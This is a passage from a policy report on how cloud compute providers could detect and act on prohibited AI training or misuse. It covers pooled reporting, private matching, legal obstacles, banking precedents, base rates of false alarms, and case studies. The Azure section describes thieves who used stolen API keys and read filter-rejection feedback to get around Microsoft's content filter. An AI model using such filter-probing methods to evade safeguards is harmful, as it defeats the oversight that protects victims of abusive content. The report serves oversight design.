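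The paper identifies one case in which the method fails, a run whose parts exchange almost no data. When the paper was written, nobody had shown that such a run could work at the frontier. It suggests that governments watch the research and that proof from the hardware itself may become necessary.

The number of providers determines how low the reporting level has to be, although the paper states that the precise number "is not significant". If a run of size *T* is divided among *N* providers, at least one of them must host *T/N* or more. With ten providers, a reporting level of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore certain to reveal at least one part of any run above 10²⁵, and the central body can then ask the other nine about that customer. With a hundred providers, the level would have to be 10²³ for the same guarantee. About 325 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and about 32 can reach 10²³, and far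 more companies rent 32 chips than 325.

### Training over distant sites

A developer can split a training run over time without any new technique, because a second provider's machines can continue from where the first provider's stopped. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward case. Training at several distant sites at once is harder, because the chips in an ordinary run exchange corrections to the model at every step.

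Google DeepMind has greatly reduced that exchange with a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes the newest version, in which a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. The paper reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often supply. In other tests, models trained this way scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

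NVIDIA has trained a much larger model, with 340 billion weights, in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. It used about 3,000 GPUs in total and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. The run in the example would need more GPUs, about 9,700 H100s, but is still achievable.

In both experiments, one company managed the whole run. Such companies want to train across sites because they are running out of power at individual sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Google has already trained Gemini "across multiple sites", according to a statement quoted on Glenn Lockwood's page *multicluster training*. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on training across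 sites.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these corporate projects from community training, in which volunteers or small firms pool their machines over the internet with no central point of control. Community projects are much smaller. One of the largest is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants used ordinary internet connections and could join or leave at any time.

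Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that decentralized projects were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs in December 2025. They had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks much larger decentralized runs are technically feasible, but doubts that they can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. They could reach legal thresholds much sooner. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so another year of twentyfold growth would bring a community project roughly to that level. No compute provider would be able to report the whole run.

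The evidence suggests that regulators should assume a customer of professional providers can practically split a training run among four of them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that distributed training could weaken rules that assume large, detectable clusters. Such training still produces traffic. In Google's simulations, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional method. Over 90 days, a link running at the lower rate would carry about 800 terabytes. A provider would notice that much data, but a company's backups or video archive could produce as much, so the volume alone would be weak evidence of training.

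### How many providers there are

According to Synergy Research Group's figures for late 2025, AWS had a little under 30% of the cloud market, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 14%. An agreement among these three would cover most cloud spending but leave out more than a third.

Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. If the five largest owners held 71% of it, everyone else had about 4.5 million, enough for almost 1,900 blocks of 2,400 chips. Much of this capacity belongs to companies that use it themselves, but even a tenth of it could host a quarter of the example run many times over. Seferis and Fist's assumption of fewer than ten providers is plausible for a single enormous run, but much less plausible for a smaller run split into pieces.

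Neoclouds, the smaller GPU clouds, are growing quickly. Synergy estimated their revenue at more than $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, about three times the figure a year earlier. CoreWeave's annual revenue rose from $1.9 billion in 2024 to about $5.1 billion in 2025. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, many separate owners offer machines. A marketplace may have records of a customer's total rentals even when no single owner does, so a scheme should ask the marketplace for them.

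Resale makes it harder to total computing use across providers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and also provides cloud services to its own customers. CoreWeave may record a block of chip-hours under Microsoft's name while Microsoft records the same block under the name of the customer that used it. Adding the two records together would count those chip-hours twice. Each record therefore has to state whether the buyer is the end user, and each block of machines needs an identifier that stays the same each time it is resold.

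### Four designs

Providers could pool their records in several ways, which differ mainly in who gets to see the customers' names and totals.

| Design | Who learns what | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a government body | The agency learns the names and totals of large customers; providers learn nothing about each other | A new law, agency staff and a reporting system at each provider | Foreign providers don't report; one leak exposes the whole industry's customers |
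| Clearing house run by industry | Its staff learn names and totals; providers learn only that a customer's total is too high | Staff, security and legal advice, shared among members | Providers stay out, or use it to watch their rivals |
| Private matching | Providers or a regulator learn only which customers are above the threshold | Special software and audits; little computation | The same customer appears under different identifiers; a provider enters false data |
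| Common standards without sharing | Nobody learns anything until an investigator asks | Keeping records in an agreed format | A split run stays invisible unless something else raises suspicion |

Reporting to a government body is the simplest arrangement to operate. Every month, each provider sends its customers' identifiers and total computation, and the agency adds up the totals for each customer. The agency can compel a missing provider to report and can compare the figures with what a developer has declared. But it acquires a detailed record of who is building what, which a later government could use for industrial policy or to put pressure on particular companies. American providers would need either their customers' consent or an exception to the Stored Communications Act.

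A clearing house could start without a new law, because existing law generally lets American providers give customer records to private parties that don't act for the government. Employing 15 analysts and engineers at $200,000 each would cost a modest $3 million a year, or $300,000 for each of ten members. Getting providers to join is harder than funding it, and a customer determined to evade monitoring would choose a provider that hadn't joined.

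Private matching tries to produce the same result without a central list. Simply exchanging hashes of customers' registration numbers would not work, because company registers are public and a rival could hash every entry and compare. A technique called private set intersection avoids this problem. Provider A converts each customer's number into a large number *x* and raises it to a secret power *a*, and provider B raises the result to its own secret power *b*. They do the same in the opposite order with B's list. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so neither can work out the other's secret. Because

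(*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ

a shared customer produces the same value on both lists, and the other entries look random. An ordinary computer can compare a few thousand large customers in seconds.

The providers then have to add up the customer's computation. In the example, each of the four splits its 7.5 (in units of 10²⁴ FLOP) into four random numbers that add up to 7.5. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each provider then adds up the four numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The published sums add up to 30, which is above the threshold of 10, and no provider has told another its own total. But if only two providers share a customer, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The software should therefore reveal only whether the total is above the threshold, which takes more computation but is still practical for lists of this size.

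The mathematics can't correct bad identity data. If one provider knows the customer as a Singapore subsidiary and another as its American parent, the numbers won't match. A dishonest provider could also find out which of its sales prospects buy from a rival by adding them to its list. Sending the results only to a regulator or auditor would remove much of the incentive to do this.

Common standards would help all the other designs and are worth adopting even if providers share no information. The standards would define how to identify a company's ultimate parent, which number format to assume when converting chip-hours to FLOP, and how long to keep records. Investigators could then combine records from several providers after an incident without spending months making them comparable. Providers could also ask each large customer to declare the computing power it rents elsewhere.

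Providers could reasonably agree on the standards first, then run private matching on customers who use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and send a customer's name to a government body only when the combined total crosses the legal threshold. The agency would then know about the few customers above that threshold, and the providers would learn very little about each other. A law or contract clause would still have to permit the final report, and the system would cover only participating providers.

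### Competition law and trade secrets

Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same large customers, so a list of how many chips each customer rents from each provider would be commercially valuable to all three. American courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that an exchange of prices between sellers in a concentrated market was illegal, even though the sellers had not agreed on what to charge.

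The Justice Department used to treat some information exchanges as safe if an independent party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and the published figures combined data from at least five companies, none contributing more than 25%. It withdrew that guidance in February 2023. A compute pool would have had trouble meeting the conditions anyway, because it has to identify individual customers and because three-month-old data would arrive after a 90-day run had finished.

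In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for an infringement. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission suggests precautions such as combining data and using an independent third party.

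A well-designed pool could probably satisfy both systems. It should exclude prices and future capacity, keep sales staff away from the data, and return only the answer a provider needs. Each provider should also decide for itself how to respond to a customer, since an agreement among competitors to refuse to serve a customer could be an illegal boycott.

Trade secret law protects the customer as well as the provider. The size and timing of a training run can be trade secrets if the customer gains a commercial advantage from keeping them confidential and takes reasonable steps to do so. A provider that shared them in breach of its contract could be sued under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or the national laws that implement the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The US act protects individuals who confidentially report suspected crimes to officials, but it doesn't clearly protect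 a company that sends routine reports on lawful customers. Private matching reduces this risk, and the customer's consent would largely remove it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with several of these problems for computer security. It lets private companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government despite other laws, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules. Before sharing, a company has to remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

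The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September 2026. That date has also passed, so a provider would have to confirm that the Act has been renewed again before relying on its protection. Repeated short extensions are poorly suited to a permanent pool, because companies need to know that the protection will still exist next year.

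Even when in force, the Act covers only some of the information a compute pool needs. A provider could use it to warn others about the internet addresses and malicious code of a group using AI to break into networks. The Act does not cover a customer's total of 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because training a large model is not an attack on a computer and the total is therefore not a "cyber threat indicator". Congress could extend that definition or, probably better, write a separate law that names the data providers may share and the purposes they may use them for.

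### What banks and online platforms have tried

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets American banks share information with each other about possible money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank registers with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, and checks that the other bank has registered too. If it also keeps the information secure and uses it only for permitted purposes, its customers can't sue it for the sharing. Compute providers could use the same combination of voluntary registration and immunity.

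The bank model has a serious weakness for split runs, because a bank normally asks another for information when something already looks wrong. In the four-way example, no provider has a reason to ask. Section 314(a) of the same Act offers a partial remedy. FinCEN sends the names of suspects to more than 14,000 financial institutions, usually every two weeks, and they search their records and report any matches. A compute regulator could send providers a similar request after one of them reported a customer above the lower level of 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the bank rule requires credible evidence or reasonable suspicion of a crime, and a large computing bill does not meet that standard.

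Five Dutch banks went further in 2020 and founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to look for suspicious patterns across their combined payments. This is closer to what a compute pool would do, since no bank could see the patterns alone. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the project down because new EU rules against money laundering left too little room for joint monitoring on that scale. The same year, Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share details of customers whose behaviour crosses set warning levels. A statute protects the banks that take part. The two cases suggest that providers should get a clear legal basis before they build the system.

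Online platforms have had more success with child sexual abuse images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009, turns an image into a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing. Platforms compare users' uploads with shared lists of known images, without having to tell each other who their users are. This works because the same illegal image has much the same fingerprint on every platform. Cloud providers could share fingerprints of known attack scripts too, but if a training run were split across four providers, the parts would have no fingerprint linking them to each other.

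The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI companies have to an industry group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members include the three largest cloud providers, so they could plausibly use it to draft common standards. But they belong to it as AI developers, and their agreement doesn't call for pooling data on how much computing each customer uses in total. The neoclouds would also have good reason to distrust a clearing house run by their largest competitors and several of their customers.

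### Providers outside the pool

A pool can still work when some providers refuse to join. In the four-way example, it would record 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP if three providers took part and 1.5 × 10²⁵ if two did, both above the threshold. If only one took part, the pool would contain no more information than that provider already has.

Chinese providers such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud are the hardest to include. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An American or European regulator would therefore have to deal with the Chinese government, which is unlikely to hand over a list of its AI developers. Seferis and Fist regard coordination between jurisdictions as the main obstacle to sharing, and note that providers might start sharing voluntarily before an international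 body exists.

The United States has more influence over providers in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, because those providers want American chips. It could require them to join a pool as a condition of future export licences, much as the November 2026 rule already gives operators a reason to check their tenants. This influence will weaken if Chinese chips become a good substitute. A licence condition would also do little about chips that a provider already owns and doesn't need to replace for several years.

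A chip registry could at least show how much computing power lies outside the pool. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, along with identity checks on chip buyers, as part of a system for pausing dangerous training. If the registry showed that a non-member provider owned 5,000 H100s, a regulator could calculate that those chips would perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, under the same assumptions as before. The regulator still wouldn't know who had used the chips, but it could decide whether the provider was large enough to be worth pursuing.

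## From a warning signal to a decision

A classifier, an identity check or records pooled from several providers can only produce a warning. The provider still has to find out whether the warning is correct, without opening more customer data than it needs, and then choose a response that does less harm than the misuse would.

### The procedure step by step

No law prescribes who decides what when a compute provider investigates a customer. The table shows one reasonable division of the work, in which the steps become more expensive and intrusive as the case goes on.

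| Step | What happens | Who decides | What the provider records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | A customer passes a limit on chips, total computation or flagged prompts | Nobody; the rule is automatic | The rule, its version and the reading that triggered it |
| Identity re-checked | Staff look for new owners, new sources of payment, linked accounts and stolen login details | A KYC analyst | The documents checked and what has changed |
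| Workload classified | Software compares readings from the machines with the customer's declaration | A technical analyst | The classifier's version and score, and the declaration |
| Customer asked | The provider describes the mismatch and asks for an explanation | A compliance officer | The question, the deadline and the answer |
| Targeted inspection | A reviewer or outside auditor opens selected logs or examines the job | A senior compliance officer and a lawyer, jointly | The contract clause, court order or statute that permits it, and everything the reviewer opened |
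| Restriction, report or clearance | The provider acts or closes the case | Two senior people who took no part in the inspection | The reasons, the action and the result of any appeal |

Most cases should end early. If a customer's bill tripled because the company acquired a competitor, the KYC analyst can clear the case before anyone looks at the customer's workload. Sales staff should have no say at any step, because they lose income when a customer leaves.

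The provider can carry out the inspection only if the lawyer can name a legal basis for it. On a managed model service, this is usually the abuse clause in the contract. On a rented machine, it would have to be an audit clause or a court order. Without either, the provider must decide from metadata, its own business records and the customer's answers, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry in 2025.

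On its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft reads flagged prompts before asking the customer about them. Employees need a team manager's temporary approval to open the prompts, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen accounts. This order makes sense where the provider already holds the evidence. On a rented machine, however, the customer's explanation may be the only further evidence the provider can get without an auditor.

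Each step also needs a deadline. American banks have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. In 30 days, a customer could complete a third of a 90-day training run. A compute scheme would need deadlines closer to five working days for an undeclared training run and a few hours for a suspected attack. Under the same guidance, banks don't have to document their decisions not to report. A compute provider should keep at least a short note on every case it clears, because an auditor looking for missed cases would want to start with those.

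### Why most warnings are wrong

Suppose a provider's customers run 10,000 jobs, and 10 of these jobs are undeclared training runs by barred customers. A classifier catches 97% of such runs and wrongly flags 3% of the other jobs, rates close to those researchers have achieved in laboratory tests. The figures are illustrative, especially the 10, since nobody knows how common such runs are.

The classifier flags about 10 of the runs it is meant to detect and about 300 lawful jobs. Only 3% of its flags are correct, because lawful jobs outnumber such runs by 999 to 1.

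The provider could also check ownership and payment. In this example, that check catches 90% of barred customers and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones, its errors are independent of the classifier's, and the provider pursues only jobs that both have flagged.

| Jobs flagged by | Sought runs | Lawful jobs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 9.7 | 299.7 | 3% |
| The classifier and the ownership check | 8.7 | 3.0 | 74% |

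The same result follows from multiplying odds. The odds that a random job is a sought run are 10 to 9,990. Each signal multiplies them by its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

(10 / 9,990) × (0.97 / 0.03) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 2.9

Odds of 2.9 to 1 are a probability of 74%. If only one job in 10,000 were a sought run, a job flagged by both signals would have just a 23% chance of being one. Requiring both signals also raises the expected number of sought runs missed from 0.3 to 1.3 out of 10.

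### Overlapping errors

The 74% figure assumes that the two signals are independent, which real signals rarely are. The ownership check wrongly flags 1% of lawful jobs, or about 100. If its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, three of those 100 are also among the classifier's 300 false alarms. If 30 are, the share of double flags that are correct falls to 23%, and if all 100 are, it falls to 8%. The check's error rate is 1% in every case, so a provider can't tell from that rate how much the check will help. It has to measure the check's errors on jobs that the classifier has already flagged wrongly.

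Errors overlap when one innocent fact sets off both alarms. Both the classifier and the ownership check may flag a start-up with Chinese investors that trains its first large model. A security company that takes on a new client may, in the same week, write code that resembles an attack and use far more computation than usual. Errors overlap even more when two readings come from the same machine, such as power draw and chip temperature, because the readings largely measure the same thing.

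Misses overlap too. A customer careful enough to disguise its training run has probably taken care over its shareholders as well.

### How well the case for combining signals holds up

Goemans and colleagues think monitoring methods work best in combination. They give no error rates, but the example supports their view on both privacy and reviewers' time. Reviewers would investigate about 300 lawful customers if they inspected every job the classifier flagged, but only three if they waited for both signals. At 40 hours per inspection, waiting for both would cut the work from about 12,400 hours to 470.

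Their pairing of a content warning with a surge in inference does less well. Suppose a content filter is as accurate as the classifier above, and that a surge occurs in 30% of misuse cases and 10% of lawful work. Requiring both signals would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 3% to 9%, and the provider would drop 70% of the misuse cases the filter had found. It would be better to use such a weak signal to prioritize cases for review than to rule them out.

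Their exception for verified users with a legitimate purpose could remove many of the remaining false alarms. If a known business purpose explained 80% of the false double flags in the main example and 10% of the true ones, 93% of the remaining double flags would be correct. But the true cases cleared by mistake would be those with the most convincing cover stories. The reviewer also has to check whether the activity fits the customer's business, because a thief using a verified customer's account would pass any check on the customer's name.

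### Choosing an action

The ratio of false to true alarms gives a rough test of how drastic an action can be. With the classifier alone, the provider flags about 31 lawful customers for each barred one, so an action is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 31 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. With two independent signals, it has to prevent only about a third as much. A polite question could be justified by the classifier alone, but suspending a company's entire service rarely would be.

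A rate limit falls between these measures. It caps requests or additional chips, which slows an attacker while staff review the case and lets a lawful customer carry on with most of its work. It does little against an attacker who needs only one answer.

Suspension is most dangerous when other people depend on the customer. Suppose a hospital uses a managed model to summarise patients' records in its emergency department, and a thief uses one of the hospital's access keys to write malicious code. Suspending the account would stop the thief but also cut off the summaries, whereas cancelling the stolen key would stop only the thief, provided the hospital uses separate keys for separate services. Providers should therefore find out in advance which customers run urgent services and whom to call there at night.

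In some cases, a provider has no time to ask questions before it acts. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. A provider should disable such a system at once and review the decision within hours.

Questions can also tip off a guilty customer, who may then delete evidence or move elsewhere. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, explains how American law handles the same problem for banks. A bank may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. It may also tell a customer that it is restricting or closing an account over suspicious activity. But it must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, because this could alert suspects,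 discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

A compute provider could follow the same rule by discussing chip-hours and declared purposes with a customer while keeping any report secret, though the customer may still guess that a report was made. If the police want the provider to keep the account open while they investigate, they should ask in writing and for a limited period. In the United States, a court might treat monitoring that continues at the police's request as a government search.

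Even with two independent signals, about three of the 12 flagged customers are innocent and would be wrongly suspended if the provider acted on every flag. To appeal, a customer needs to know which account, which dates and what kind of activity the provider objects to. The banks' distinction between facts and reports helps here, because the customer can dispute the facts without learning whether anyone filed a report. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the service and correct the example in its classifier's training data. It should also send a correction to every agency or provider that received the warning, or the customer's next supplier may act on the same mistake.

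### Stolen keys on Azure

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on Azure OpenAI. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft's investigators found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

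According to the complaint, the group wrote a program that let people without technical skills create images using the stolen keys, and ran a relay server that passed their requests to Microsoft. The program also showed when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which helped the group work out how to get around the filter. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how the group resold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

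Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. After the case became public in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and members published personal details of the lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two suspects in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police. This unusually detailed account gives only Microsoft's side of a civil case.

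The misuse was discovered from the output generated with the keys. The account holders were real companies, so rechecking their ownership would have found nothing wrong, and suspending their accounts would have punished the victims.

### An account closed without a police report

A provider can also be accused of doing too little even after it identifies a dangerous user and suspends the account. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) describes the lawsuits that followed, including one by the provincial government.

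OpenAI says the conversations met its internal standard for suspending the account but not its higher standard for telling the police. The plaintiffs claim that the safety team recommended a police report and that executives chose only to suspend the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

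Requiring stronger evidence for a police report than for a suspension is reasonable, since a mistaken report can do a person more harm than a lost account. But OpenAI set both standards itself, and the courts will have to decide whether they were adequate. 정 recommends that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and how they will judge whether a threat is specific, has an identifiable target and is imminent. They should keep the reasons for each decision in a form that nobody can alter later. He also finds it paradoxical that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. A monitoring law could reduce this deterrent to monitoring by protecting providers that follow a documented procedure in good faith.

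OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. A rise could mean more dangerous users, a lower standard for reporting or simply more users. OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful, the report would have to state how many accounts the company flagged and suspended, how often the police acted on a referral, and how many referrals were mistaken.

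### Signs that a scheme is failing

Customers complain about false alarms, but nobody complains about missed cases, so a provider that never audits for them can't know its catch rate. Random checks don't help much when the target is rare. In the example, an auditor who examined 100 unflagged jobs at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the kind of run they were looking for.

Auditors can learn more by planting test jobs that imitate prohibited ones and counting how many the provider catches. They would need many test jobs, because a classifier that misses 3% of them would still catch every job in a batch of 100 about one time in 20. Whenever an outside source reveals a real case, the provider should also check its records to find which step failed.

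An increase in exemptions from monitoring is another bad sign. Providers should measure exemptions by the share of prompts or computation they cover, since a handful of exempt customers can account for much of the traffic. If the stolen Azure keys had belonged to a customer exempt from abuse monitoring, investigators would have had no stored prompts to examine. Exemptions should therefore expire unless a named official renews them.

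The third sign is a growing pile of unread reports, which is well documented in banking. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that from 2014 to 2023 law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in those years. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies in 2023 opened less than 3% of that decade's reports.

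Banks automatically report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious, so these figures are most relevant to compute reports triggered by a fixed number of FLOP. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO calculated that adjusting the limit for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014.

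An unread report can still be useful later. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had a main subject with at least one bank report on file. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a bank report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the system doesn't work. The 275 in the title is too low even on his own assumptions, because it covers only investigations that began with one type of bank report, the suspicious activity report. He estimates 2,631 investigations in the year, and 11.7% of that is about 308, including the roughly 275 he counts. Both numbers also leave out investigations by other agencies.

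His broader argument is stronger. He writes that if most reports help only after investigators already suspect someone, investigators could get the same information with a warrant. For compute, this is a reason to leave most records with the providers, in a common format, and to send the government only as many reports as its staff can read.

Someone also has to tell providers which reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't give banks that feedback. One partial remedy is to assign people to read the reports. The IRS leads or takes part in teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to review bank reports and assign leads. Another is to give banks less reason to report everything. Under rules proposed in 2026, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated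 or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A compute provider under a similar rule could close a weak case without fearing a penalty for one honest mistake.
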